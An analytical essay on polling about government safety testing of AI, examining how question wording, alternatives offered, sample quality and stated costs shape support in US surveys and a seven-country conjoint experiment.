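Voters may support a goal but oppose policies that impose a personal cost, as polling on climate policy shows. CalChamber surveyed 1,014 California voters in November 2024. *The People's Voice* (2025), its report on the survey, says voters generally wanted the state to play an active role in addressing climate change, but 79% thought new policies to reduce carbon emissions were more likely to raise prices. Large majorities opposed measures that would affect them directly, including new fees for driving gasoline-powered vehicles (78%) and phasing out natural gas for heating (62%).

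CalChamber has an interest in showing that regulation is expensive. Fuel is also only partly comparable to AI, because most Californians have to buy fuel, while many people use AI for free or not at all. On AI, CalChamber reports only general attitudes. The share who expected AI to affect their lives positively rose from 27% to 37% in a year, while the share who expected a negative effect fell from 35% to 29%.

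None of these polls included a dollar figure for the cost of a testing mandate, or a question about whether people would accept a tax or higher prices to pay for one. The 86% who want safety standards could include many people who would pay $20 a month for them and many who would object to paying $1. It's also unclear whether people who don't use AI would be more willing to support a mandate because higher subscription prices wouldn't affect them, or less willing to pay for it through taxes.

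A split-sample experiment could find out. A pollster could tell random groups that testing would add $1, $5 or $20 to the monthly price of an AI service, and ask whether they would still want the mandate. Suppose that 80% said yes at $1, 60% at $5 and 40% at $20. Counting each person at the highest of these prices they would accept, the average willingness to pay would be at least

$1 × (0.80 − 0.60) + $5 × (0.60 − 0.40) + $20 × 0.40 = $9.20 a month.

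Of that, $8 comes from the 40% who accepted the highest price, and some of them would probably change their minds if they actually had to pay.

The pollster would also need to ask about a realistic price. If a developer spent $10 million a year on testing a model with 100 million users, the cost would be ten cents per user per year, and the developer might not pass it on. A government review, such as the National Security Agency review in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, would also cost taxpayers money, but probably very little per household. Asking about $20 a month could turn people against a mandate that would cost them almost nothing, but asking only about ten cents would leave out the developer's possible losses from a long delay.

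## Hearing both sides first: the University of Maryland surveys on government testing

In summer 2025, 79% of Americans favored making certain AI programs pass a government test before use, even though majorities had just rated each of five arguments against the test as convincing. The survey was run by the Program for Public Consultation, a University of Maryland research group that shows people arguments for and against a policy before asking for their verdict. It is good evidence that a large majority can hear objections about cost and innovation and still want testing. But the survey had no comparison group that gave a verdict without reading the arguments, so it doesn't measure how much the objections reduced support. The tests would apply to tools for decisions such as hiring and lending, not to the most powerful models, and no argument against them mentioned China.

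### From briefing to verdict

The program calls its method a policymaking simulation because it puts respondents in roughly the position of a legislator. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that experts on each side of the debate review the entire text to check that the briefing is accurate and balanced and that the arguments are the strongest in circulation. The program revises the text in response to their feedback. Respondents then take the survey online, without a moderator or any discussion with other participants.

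For the testing proposal, they went through five steps:

1. They read a briefing on AI's benefits, such as new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and on its dangers, such as biased decisions and stolen data.
2. They read the proposal. Any new AI program that would make decisions with significant effects on people, for example about loans, jobs, medical coverage or government benefits, would have to pass tests run by the government or by an independent body that the government had verified. The tests would cover compliance with regulations, good professional practice, security and bias. A program that failed could not go into general use.
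3. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternation, and rated each from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing".
4. They rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable".
5. They said whether they favored or opposed it.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put this text to 3,610 registered voters from February 16 to 23, 2024. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated it with 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. Both samples came from opt-in panels. In 2025 the program removed people who rushed through the survey, failed an attention check or repeatedly gave the same answer. That makes sense in a study of considered opinion, but it leaves out people who can vote.

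The supposedly neutral description probably helped the proposal by telling respondents, before they read any arguments, that testing AI "would be similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Few people want untested drugs on the market, so the comparison is itself an argument for testing. The first opposing argument disputed the comparison, but respondents had already seen it three times by then.

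### What convinced people and what they decided

The table shows how many respondents found each argument very or somewhat convincing, and how many favored the test in the end.

| | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Independents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arguments for testing** | | | | | |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 86% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 74% |
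| Companies cut corners, and caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 79% |
| An AI program wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 87% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 87% | 82% | 85% | 83% | 72% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| **Arguments against testing** | | | | | |
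| Caution slows development, raises prices and hurts innovation | 51% | 60% | 65% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies can deal with risks faster than the government | 59% | 64% | 69% | 60% | 58% |
| Existing laws already hold companies liable | 56% | 62% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 49% | 59% | 66% | 54% | 54% |
| Federal bureaucrats would put their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% | 73% | 69% | 59% |
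| **Favor the test** | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |

In 2025, 59% to 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each supporting argument. The gap was wider among strong reactions, with 47% finding the supporting argument about fraud very convincing and only 20% saying the same of the opposing argument about innovation and prices. The fraud argument had the advantage of a concrete story about innocent people who lost wages and sometimes their homes, while none of the opposing arguments described a person whom testing would harm.

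The most convincing objection was about political bias in the tests, not their price. Respondents read that officials could make AI programs put liberal or conservative values ahead of doing their jobs well, and 69% found this convincing, both overall and among Democrats. Someone with that worry might accept a slow, expensive test if they trusted the people running it. Opponents of a mandate may therefore gain more by criticizing the testers than by talking about delay.

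Respondents also read in the argument about innovation that testing would cost AI businesses money, which they "would then pass \[...\] onto consumers". Polls on testing rarely mention consumer prices, as the SB 1047 polls showed. This warning gave no amount and appeared alongside several other drawbacks, so the argument's rating doesn't separately measure how people feel about paying more.

Support rose with income, from 72% among people earning less than $30,000 to 87% among those earning more than $150,000. Something linked to income, such as education, probably explains this better than poorer respondents' worry about higher prices. The same survey found almost the same pattern for a proposal to label deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, with 70% support in the lowest income group and 85% in the highest, and the arguments against labels didn't mention consumer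 prices.

Respondents also read about slower innovation in an argument for testing, which was that it is better to be cautious "even if it means slowing down some innovation" than to clean up a mess later. The argument was convincing to 84% of respondents, including 86% of Republicans. The overall figure is close to Quinnipiac's 86% for independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". But the argument also included criticism of corporations as reckless and a reminder of the problems with social media, so respondents may have been agreeing with those parts.

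The final question offered only two answers, and 79% of respondents favored the test while 20% opposed it. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on the acceptability scale, so at least 9% favored a test they considered just tolerable or worse. The lack of a "not sure" option also makes support look higher than in polls that offered one. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, which also presented both sides, support among those who took a side was 75%, close to the 79% here.

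### Parties and places

The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that support for the test barely changed between the two surveys. That is true of total support, but Republican support rose from 76% to 84% while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. If about 1,500 respondents in 2024 and 500 in 2025 were Republicans, the margin of error for the 8-point Republican rise is about 4 points, before allowing for weighting.

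The change of president may partly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. The Biden administration would have run the tests in February 2024 and the Trump administration in July 2025, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party is in charge. The first survey also included only registered voters and used a different panel company, but it isn't obvious why either difference would have this effect.

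Independents were the least supportive group in both surveys, at 71% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, but the university's release does not report their results. Only about 200 independents took part in 2025, so the 63% could be off by 6 points or more. They were also more likely to have heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, at 46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

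Support in 2025 was 74% in very red states and 85% in very blue ones. These labels cover the quarter of respondents living in the most Republican states and the quarter living in the most Democratic ones. The gap between them seems to contradict the party figures, since Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats. Some other difference between the states must explain it, perhaps education, income, or regional differences among independents. With about 300 people in each group, the true gap could be about 5 to 17 points.

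### Why a convincing objection may change nothing

Since 69% of respondents found the argument about biased bureaucrats convincing and 79% favored the test, at least 48% must have done both. Among Republicans, at least 57% did. These answers can be consistent, because respondents rated each argument separately but weighed all of them when deciding whether to favor the test. Someone can believe that testing will delay a useful hospital program by several months, and also that an untested program might deny patients treatment they need. If the second problem seems worse, they will favor the test without having rejected the first objection.

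People can also accept an argument as true without thinking it settles the question. For example, a respondent may agree that a company will be legally liable if its AI program harms someone, but still prefer to prevent the harm. Another who worries about bureaucrats' bias may assume that the proposal's independent testers would limit that bias.

A less flattering explanation is that respondents often used "convincing" to mean little more than "reasonable". The first supporting argument was that the government should treat AI like new drugs, and the first opposing argument was that these AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". Since 83% found the first convincing and 60% the second, at least 43% found both convincing, even though they read one right after the other. They may have liked other parts of each argument, but many were probably giving credit to any well-written case. The scale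 encouraged this because it had no neutral answer.

How convincing people found the arguments doesn't reliably predict their final positions, as the responses from independents show. Independents were more than twice as likely as Republicans to oppose the test (37% against 16%), yet on average fewer of them found an opposing argument convincing (56% against 68%). Fewer also found a supporting argument convincing (74% against 83%). The gap between the supporting and opposing averages doesn't predict final positions either, because it was slightly larger among independents than among Republicans.

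The change over time also suggests that support for testing doesn't depend mainly on how convincing people find the arguments. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Republicans who found the opposing arguments convincing rose by 3 to 14 points, depending on the argument, while their average rating of the supporting arguments stayed the same. Based on these ratings, Republican support for testing should have fallen, but it rose by 8 points. A campaign that learns 60% of voters find its message about innovation "convincing" therefore still knows very little about how many votes the message will win.

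Steven Kull, the program's director, concludes that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. Respondents' verdicts fit that description well, but their ratings of the arguments are weaker evidence that they are wary of regulation, since people who call both sides convincing may not be very wary of either regulation or unconstrained AI.

### Whether the arguments changed the verdict

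Respondents who found an objection convincing include people who had always opposed government testing, people who turned against it after reading the objection, and people who supported it throughout. Only the second group lowered support, and the survey data don't show which respondents belong to it.

The program has since asked a similar question, apparently without presenting the arguments first. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,509 adults in February 2026 favored requiring new AI programs that make critical decisions to pass a government-designed test, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. The program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) says the 2026 questions were picked from earlier "in-depth" surveys in which people received briefings and rated arguments, which implies that the 2026 respondents did not.

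If so, support was 79% with the arguments and 78% without them, which suggests that reading both sides made little difference overall. This is weak evidence because the surveys took place six months apart and their wording was not identical. Republican support was also 6 points lower in 2026 than in 2025, while Democratic support was about the same. The objections and the supporting arguments could also each have had a large effect but cancelled each other out.

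Separating these effects would require randomly assigning respondents to four groups, each reading one version: the proposal alone, with the objections, with the supporting arguments, or with both. The 2025 sample was too small. With about 300 people per group, the difference between any two groups would have had a margin of error of about 6.4 points. But in May and June 2026 the program surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where overall support for the test ranged from 71% to 85%. Dividing that sample into four groups of 4,891 would have reduced the margin to about 1.6 points, or slightly more after weighting. The program could evidently recruit enough people for a precise answer, and the main obstacle may be the cost of a longer survey.

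### Treaties and the advantage of rivals

None of the ten arguments mentioned falling behind China or any other country, a serious gap in a survey that aims to present the strongest case on each side. The program had reused its arguments from early 2024, and the sources it cites for the case against testing date mostly from 2023. The arguments were a fair selection when the program wrote them, but days before the 2025 survey began, the White House released an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation on the grounds that it would keep the United States from dominating AI. Respondents therefore judged the mandate without hearing the administration's main objection to it.

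The closest equivalent came later in the survey and concerned a proposed international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without a human decision. Respondents read the argument that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would have an advantage over those that obeyed the treaty, and that "We should not tie our arm behind our back." In 2025, 60% found this argument convincing, including 65% of Republicans, 58% of Democrats and 52% of independents. Still, 74% favored working for the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

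The rating doesn't measure the point about rivals alone, because respondents read in the same paragraph that AI weapons would be more accurate, spare civilians and keep soldiers safer. The "arm behind our back" argument should also be stronger against an American testing mandate, which wouldn't bind other countries as a treaty would. But giving up a weapon weakens a country's defenses much more directly than testing software does, and 74% still backed the treaty.

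Support for the treaty had been 81% in 2024, when 54% found the argument convincing. The February 2026 survey found 79% support for a similar treaty, so growing concern about rivals may not explain the 7-point fall in 2025. If the 2026 respondents read no arguments, their higher support could mean that reading the arguments lowered support for the treaty by a few points in 2025. The 2025 proposal also included a United Nations agency that would inspect American weapons, which the program's published 2026 wording does not mention. That alone could have put off some voters.

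It is harder to say how the 79% support for testing would carry over to frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. The fear that the United States will lose a technological race is more plausible when testing delays the country's most powerful model than when it delays a bank's loan software. But an untested frontier model could also do much more harm than a wrongly rejected loan. In 2024, 77% of voters favored a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, with inspections to check that humans could always shut them down. The only opposing argument they read was about national sovereignty and the power of an international agency, so that question didn't test the fear of losing the lead either.

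## Eight wordings in one poll: the AI Policy Institute in June 2026

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Majorities favored oversight even when the question included an objection about red tape or slower innovation. The 19-point range doesn't measure how much support those objections eroded, because the same people answered all eight questions, and the questions differed in the policy or in the alternative to it. The poll is more useful for showing how much a result depends on the alternative voters are offered.

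### The same voters, eight times

The institute, which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 through opt-in panels.

The margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from weighting, which gave less influence to people who failed attention checks. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of

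0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 544 people.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions, where a split sample would have about 500. Everyone therefore answered every version, so nobody can attribute the differences to wording alone. This contradicts AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which states that the survey compared framings through "split-sample experiments", a method most polls on testing lack.

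The table uses the full wordings from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Where a question offered two approaches, "against" means the share who chose the lighter one. Everyone else was unsure.

| Question | Case against oversight in the question | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for | Ages 18–34 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% | 75% |
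| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | 46% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Companies need help to innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% | 55% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
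| Required or voluntary government review | None | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| A formal review process before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% | 49% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Too much influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 51% |

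The bill is the closest of these to a testing mandate, and 71% supported it after reading arguments for and against it. Only 59% supported government testing for national security risks, even though that question described an existing arrangement with AI companies and didn't propose a new legal duty. At least 12% of voters must have supported the bill but not the government's tests. This may be because companies would run the tests under the bill, while government experts run them in the other question.

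The order of the questions may also have mattered. In the published order, government testing was the first AI question and the bill came twenty questions later. By then respondents had answered questions about losing control of AI, off switches and bioweapons. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2008 experiment in which 81% of people who had first answered a similar question about Democratic leaders wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama, compared with 66% of those who had not. An effect of that size could explain the whole gap between the bill and the government tests.

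### Objections about speed and red tape

The choice between safety review and AI opportunity came closest to the usual political argument. Respondents read that some leaders in the executive branch wanted to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", and that some officials had "more recently" become concerned about national security. Respondents favored safety review by 69% to 19%.

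The wording favored that result. The safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the opportunity option mentioned only that companies would develop AI quickly and gave no example of anything useful they might develop. The question also included no claim that review would make the country lose its lead, so voters could choose review and still expect to stay ahead, as they could in the Fox News question of December 2025.

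Respondents preferred drug-style review to light-touch oversight by a similar margin, 68% to 20%. This time the introduction warned that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation. But the light-touch option also had an obvious drawback, since the government would step in "mainly after problems occur". The comparison with new drugs probably helped drug-style review, as it may have in the University of Maryland surveys.

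The institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its question about required or voluntary review gave no argument for either side. Of the eight wordings, it is therefore the best for learning whether voters want a legal duty. Under both options, the federal government would review the most advanced models before release, and the only difference was whether companies could refuse. Voters who liked government testing but disliked compulsion could choose a realistic alternative, similar to the voluntary program Trump had created eight days earlier. Even so, 65% wanted required review and 22% wanted voluntary review.

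This result can't serve as a baseline for the others because respondents had read about slower AI development in each of the previous two questions, and some would still have had it in mind. So the fact that support was also 65% in the question just before, which did state objections, doesn't show that the objections had no effect.

The stated costs were also mild. When Pew asked about military action in Iraq in January 2003, 68% favored it, but only 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". So a stated cost can change many answers if it is concrete and serious. "Slower innovation" is neither concrete nor serious, and none of the eight questions specified how long a review would take or what it might delay.

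None of the eight wordings named China either. A separate question on working with other countries to set shared safety standards did, and support was much lower, with 55% in favor and 26% opposed. Opponents in that question argued that such agreements could slow American progress while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support for shared standards was 49% among Republicans, 23 points lower than for the testing bill, and the drop among Democrats was 17 points. The mention of China may have caused part of the drop, but the question also included a warning that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. That is a good reason to dislike an international agreement, but it is irrelevant to a domestic testing mandate.

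### What voters can choose instead

In a forced choice, support for a policy can change substantially with the alternative offered, even if nobody changes their mind about the policy. The institute asked two questions that offered an identically worded ban on new data centers in the respondent's community. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, which 47% chose.

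At least 19% of voters therefore chose the ban in one question but not in the other. Those answers are consistent if these voters prefer regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centers. The guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, so some people may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The effect was even larger for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safety standards. Advocates and opponents of halting AI development could each claim public support by quoting only one of these two consecutive questions.

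The same caution applies to the 78% support for mandatory standards, because the question offered only one alternative, in which AI systems would face no regulatory requirements and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Most voters preferred a ban to that approach, so the 78% is little evidence of how standards would fare against a moderate alternative. The 65% support for required review is a better guide to a debate in Congress, where opponents of a mandate are more likely to propose voluntary testing than no rules at all.

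The institute offered a similar choice in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose mandatory standards and 7% chose no regulation. Unlike the 2026 version, those standards would have required a government board to approve models before deployment, yet support was only 5 points lower. The surveys were seventeen months apart, so this is weak evidence about pre-release approval, but it fits the idea that almost any safety policy polls well when the alternative is no regulation.

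### Republicans and the Trump administration

The institute calls party differences "negligible" and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines show several wider ones. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose safety review over AI opportunity, and 12 points more likely to choose drug-style review over a light touch. The gap was 17 points on banning more powerful AI rather than leaving it unregulated (73% against 56%).

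Democrats were more supportive of oversight in all five forced choices, but Republicans were at least as supportive in all three questions about a single proposal. Offering a lighter approach to regulation probably attracts Republicans who would otherwise have accepted the proposal. If so, polls that ask only whether people support testing will make the parties look closer than they are when voters consider an alternative. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported an even wider gap in an October survey of registered voters, in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

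The notable exception is government testing for national security risks, which 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported. Republicans may have been more supportive because the question described something the Trump administration was already doing. Support for the testing bill, which the question attributed to Congress, was 72% in both parties. Greater Republican concern about national security seems a weaker explanation, because Democrats were more likely to choose the safety-review option, which listed almost the same dangers.

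The 9-point Republican advantage could also be mostly chance, because its margin of error is about 10 points after weighting. Grouping voters by their 2024 vote almost eliminates the gap, with 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters in support.

The administration's influence is easier to see in a poll that Morning Consult conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation on May 8–10. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 71% of 750 Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

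Before the testing question, respondents read that Trump was considering government tests and favored some safeguards. They also chose between the former AI czar David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to keep things safe. Bessent won 71% to 12%. Republicans therefore had good reason to think that supporting testing was loyal to their party. The poll's sponsor also wanted this result. Rocco says in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* that it had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing.

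Yet the result is close to the AI Policy Institute's, which came from a question that didn't mention Trump. In June, 62% of Republicans preferred required review, 24% preferred voluntary review and 14% were unsure. Americans for Responsible Innovation offered no "not sure" option on this question. Among Republicans who took a side in the institute's poll, support for required review was

0.62 / (0.62 + 0.24) ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

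Both polls found that about seven in ten Republicans with an opinion wanted compulsory testing, even though the questions differed in who would do the testing and which options they offered. The agreement could be a coincidence, and the two sponsors have similar goals. Neither question stated a cost.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll also showed how leaving out an alternative can inflate support. Two questions later, it asked the same Republicans how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a required review like the Food and Drug Administration's, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". Although 29% had just declined to make testing compulsory, 91% now chose some form of compulsory review, so at least 20% must have done both. Voluntary testing was no longer an option, and the only alternative to compulsory review was "neither",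 which didn't name a policy.

### Voters under 35

Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% supported required review and 28% preferred voluntary review, compared with 74% and 15% of those 65 or over. Fewer young voters supported the formal review process (44%) or the testing bill (46%, with 32% opposed). Among voters aged 35 to 49, 72% supported the bill and 10% opposed it, so the sharpest change was between the two youngest groups.

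Sample quality is one possible reason. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* warns that people who click through surveys for the reward are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 study, errors for these groups were nearly twice as large as for the general population.

A rough check suggests that random clicking can't explain most of the gap. If careless respondents picked each of the three answers equally often, a third of them would have chosen no regulation over mandatory standards. Only 8% of voters under 35 chose it, so at most about 24% of the group could have been answering at random. Removing them would raise support for the bill to

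(0.46 − 0.24 / 3) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.50, or 50%,

which is still 22 points below the next age group. The check would fail if careless respondents favored particular answers, and with only 215 people in the youngest group, the 46% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Among young voters, 75% chose mandatory standards over no regulation, so they aren't against rules in general. They may be more easily persuaded by arguments about government control, or they may distrust the government that would do the reviewing. Of young voters, 63% disapproved of Trump's performance, compared with 57% of voters overall, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the bill would have companies run the tests.

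A Fox News poll in May 2026 found a similar age gap using a random sample from a voter file, so the institute's result is less likely to come only from its panel. AP-NORC found that people under 30 worry more than older people about the pace of AI, which seems to point the other way, but that finding was about the technology, not what the government should do about it.

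## Safety against innovation in seven countries: Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment

In a December 2025 experiment, people in seven countries chose between paired proposals for regulating AI. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, they chose safety about 61% of the time overall and about 65% of the time in the United States. The American figure is well below the 80% of Americans who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's 2025 poll, probably in large part because respondents in the experiment could choose innovation without giving up regulation. The proposals included neither a testing requirement nor a cost, so the experiment can't show how much support a testing mandate would lose once people heard what it would cost.

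### Nine choices between two proposals

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company Dynata recruited the participants from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and randomly varied the features of the proposals participants saw.

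Each proposal had three features, and each feature came in two versions:

| Feature | More popular version | Less popular version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the regulation would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" | 12.5 points |
| Mode: who would develop it | "government authorities" | "technology firms" | 2.9 points |
| Level: where it would apply | "international level" | "national level" | 2.9 points |

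Respondents saw three pairs of proposals on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Before each set, they read a short text that gave a benefit and a danger of about equal weight. For the workplace, these were economic growth and lost jobs. For each pair, respondents picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

People chose proposals with a safety objective about 56% of the time and those with an innovation objective about 44%. This gap is roughly four times as large as the gap for either mode or level, so the objective mattered more than the two combined. Based on Lundgren and Tallberg's regression results, people would choose a safety proposal with the less popular mode and level about 53% of the time, and an innovation proposal with the more popular mode and level about 47%.

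The ratings were closer, averaging about 4.7 for safety proposals and 4.5 for innovation proposals, both above the neutral score of 4. Many respondents therefore liked both kinds of regulation and chose safety by a narrow margin.

### How often safety beats innovation

The 56% is lower than the share of people who choose safety when it competes with innovation, because some pairs contained two safety proposals. One of the two had to lose, which pulls the average towards 50%. If the researchers had drawn every feature independently, the objectives would have matched in half of the pairs. With p as the share of choices that safety wins when the objectives differ,

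0.56 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p,

and p is 0.62, or 62%.

The features weren't quite independent, however, because the survey platform never showed two identical proposals. Three features with two versions each make 8 possible proposals and 64 possible pairs, counting left and right separately. The objective is the same in 32 of them. Without the 8 identical pairs, 24 of the remaining 56 pairs have matching objectives, or about 43%. Using the more precise marginal mean of 56.25%,

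0.5625 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p,

and p is about 0.61. A quicker way to get there is to multiply the 12.5-point gap by 0.875 and add the result to 50%.

Lundgren and Tallberg report how often each option was chosen, averaged over all the alternatives it faced, as most political scientists still do. A newspaper that reported this result as "56% choose safety" would be making an understandable mistake. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) recommends analyzing the choice between two options directly, partly because the result is easier to understand.

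### From Britain to China

The table gives each country's gaps, taken from the supplement, and the share of choices in which people picked safety when the objectives differed. A minus sign means people preferred technology firms or national regulation.

| Country | Safety over innovation, gap in points | Safety's share when objectives differ | Government over firms | International over national |
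|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 53% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese result is not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg call the Indian preference for safety modest in their main text, but their supplement shows that it also falls just short of significance.

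The two near misses don't mean the same thing. The 95% confidence interval for China runs from just below zero to just under 3 points, so Chinese respondents had at most a slight preference for safety. The interval for India extends to about 6 points. It is wider because few people with little education took part, and the pollsters had to count some respondents up to 17 times as heavily as the average. A common formula divides the sample size by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights:

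2,060 / (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307.

The Indian sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people, and the South African sample is no more precise. The American sample needed little weighting, so it keeps almost all of its precision.

The Chinese results also show that support for regulation is different from concern for safety. Of the seven countries, China had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, at 5.6 out of 7, but Chinese respondents were almost indifferent between regulation for safety and regulation for innovation. They cared much more about who would be in charge, and preferred their government to technology firms by a wider margin than respondents in the other six countries. Asking people only whether AI needs regulation would put China ahead of Britain without revealing these preferences.

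Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because of those countries' large AI sectors and earlier stage of development. That is plausible, but South Africa has a similar income level to China and a much stronger preference for safety. The seven countries differ in income, political system and exposure to AI, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

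Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation. A May 2026 Fox News poll also found voters evenly split on coordinating AI rules with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the current American approach as national, market-led and focused on innovation, and conclude that it is the one least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. That ranking is correct, but nearly all of the mismatch comes from the focus on innovation over safety. In the United States, the most and least popular combinations of features are 20 points apart, and the choice of objective accounts for 17 of those points.

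### Safety in war

Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was 13.7 points for warfare, compared with 12.1 for the workplace and 11.8 for policing. If fear of losing to a rival makes people less careful about AI, the effect should appear in the choices about warfare. Before choosing between proposals on military AI, respondents read that some people see these technologies as a way to gain an advantage on the battlefield, and they also read about the danger of arms races.

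The battlefield argument evidently didn't make people choose innovation more often. The preference for international regulation was also strongest for warfare, at 5 points, although respondents in China strongly favored national rules for that use. This fits the 2018 arms-race experiment, in which an article about staying ahead of China barely changed Americans' views.

But the text didn't name an enemy or claim that safety rules would help one. Respondents may also have understood "people's safety" differently in this setting. Some may have thought of protection from their own side's autonomous weapons, and others of protection from an attack, which is a reason to want better weapons.

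### Who cares less about safety

People who saw AI as an opportunity had a weaker preference for safety than people who saw it as a risk. The preference was also weaker among people who thought AI's consequences were predictable and among people who expected AI to affect them positively. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted all three patterns. They infer that public preferences will change as people experience AI's effects.

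The inference is reasonable, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to worry about AI. The comparison also pools the seven countries. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and had the weakest preference for safety, so differences between countries may explain some of the apparent link between optimism and support for innovation.

The same problem affects the most politically interesting result, which concerns elites. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among elites. By the conversion above, elites chose safety over innovation about 7 points less often than the comparison group when the two competed. Their preference for government over technology firms was also 8.6 points stronger.

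If politicians mostly talk to elites, they will underestimate how much other voters care about safety. But the elites in this sample probably came disproportionately from India and China, since 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13% in the British, German and American samples. The elites' preferences (less interest in safety, more trust in government) also resemble those of Chinese respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned the comparison between elites and other respondents in advance, and they don't mention adjusting it for country. Repeating it within each country would show how much of the difference reflects social position.

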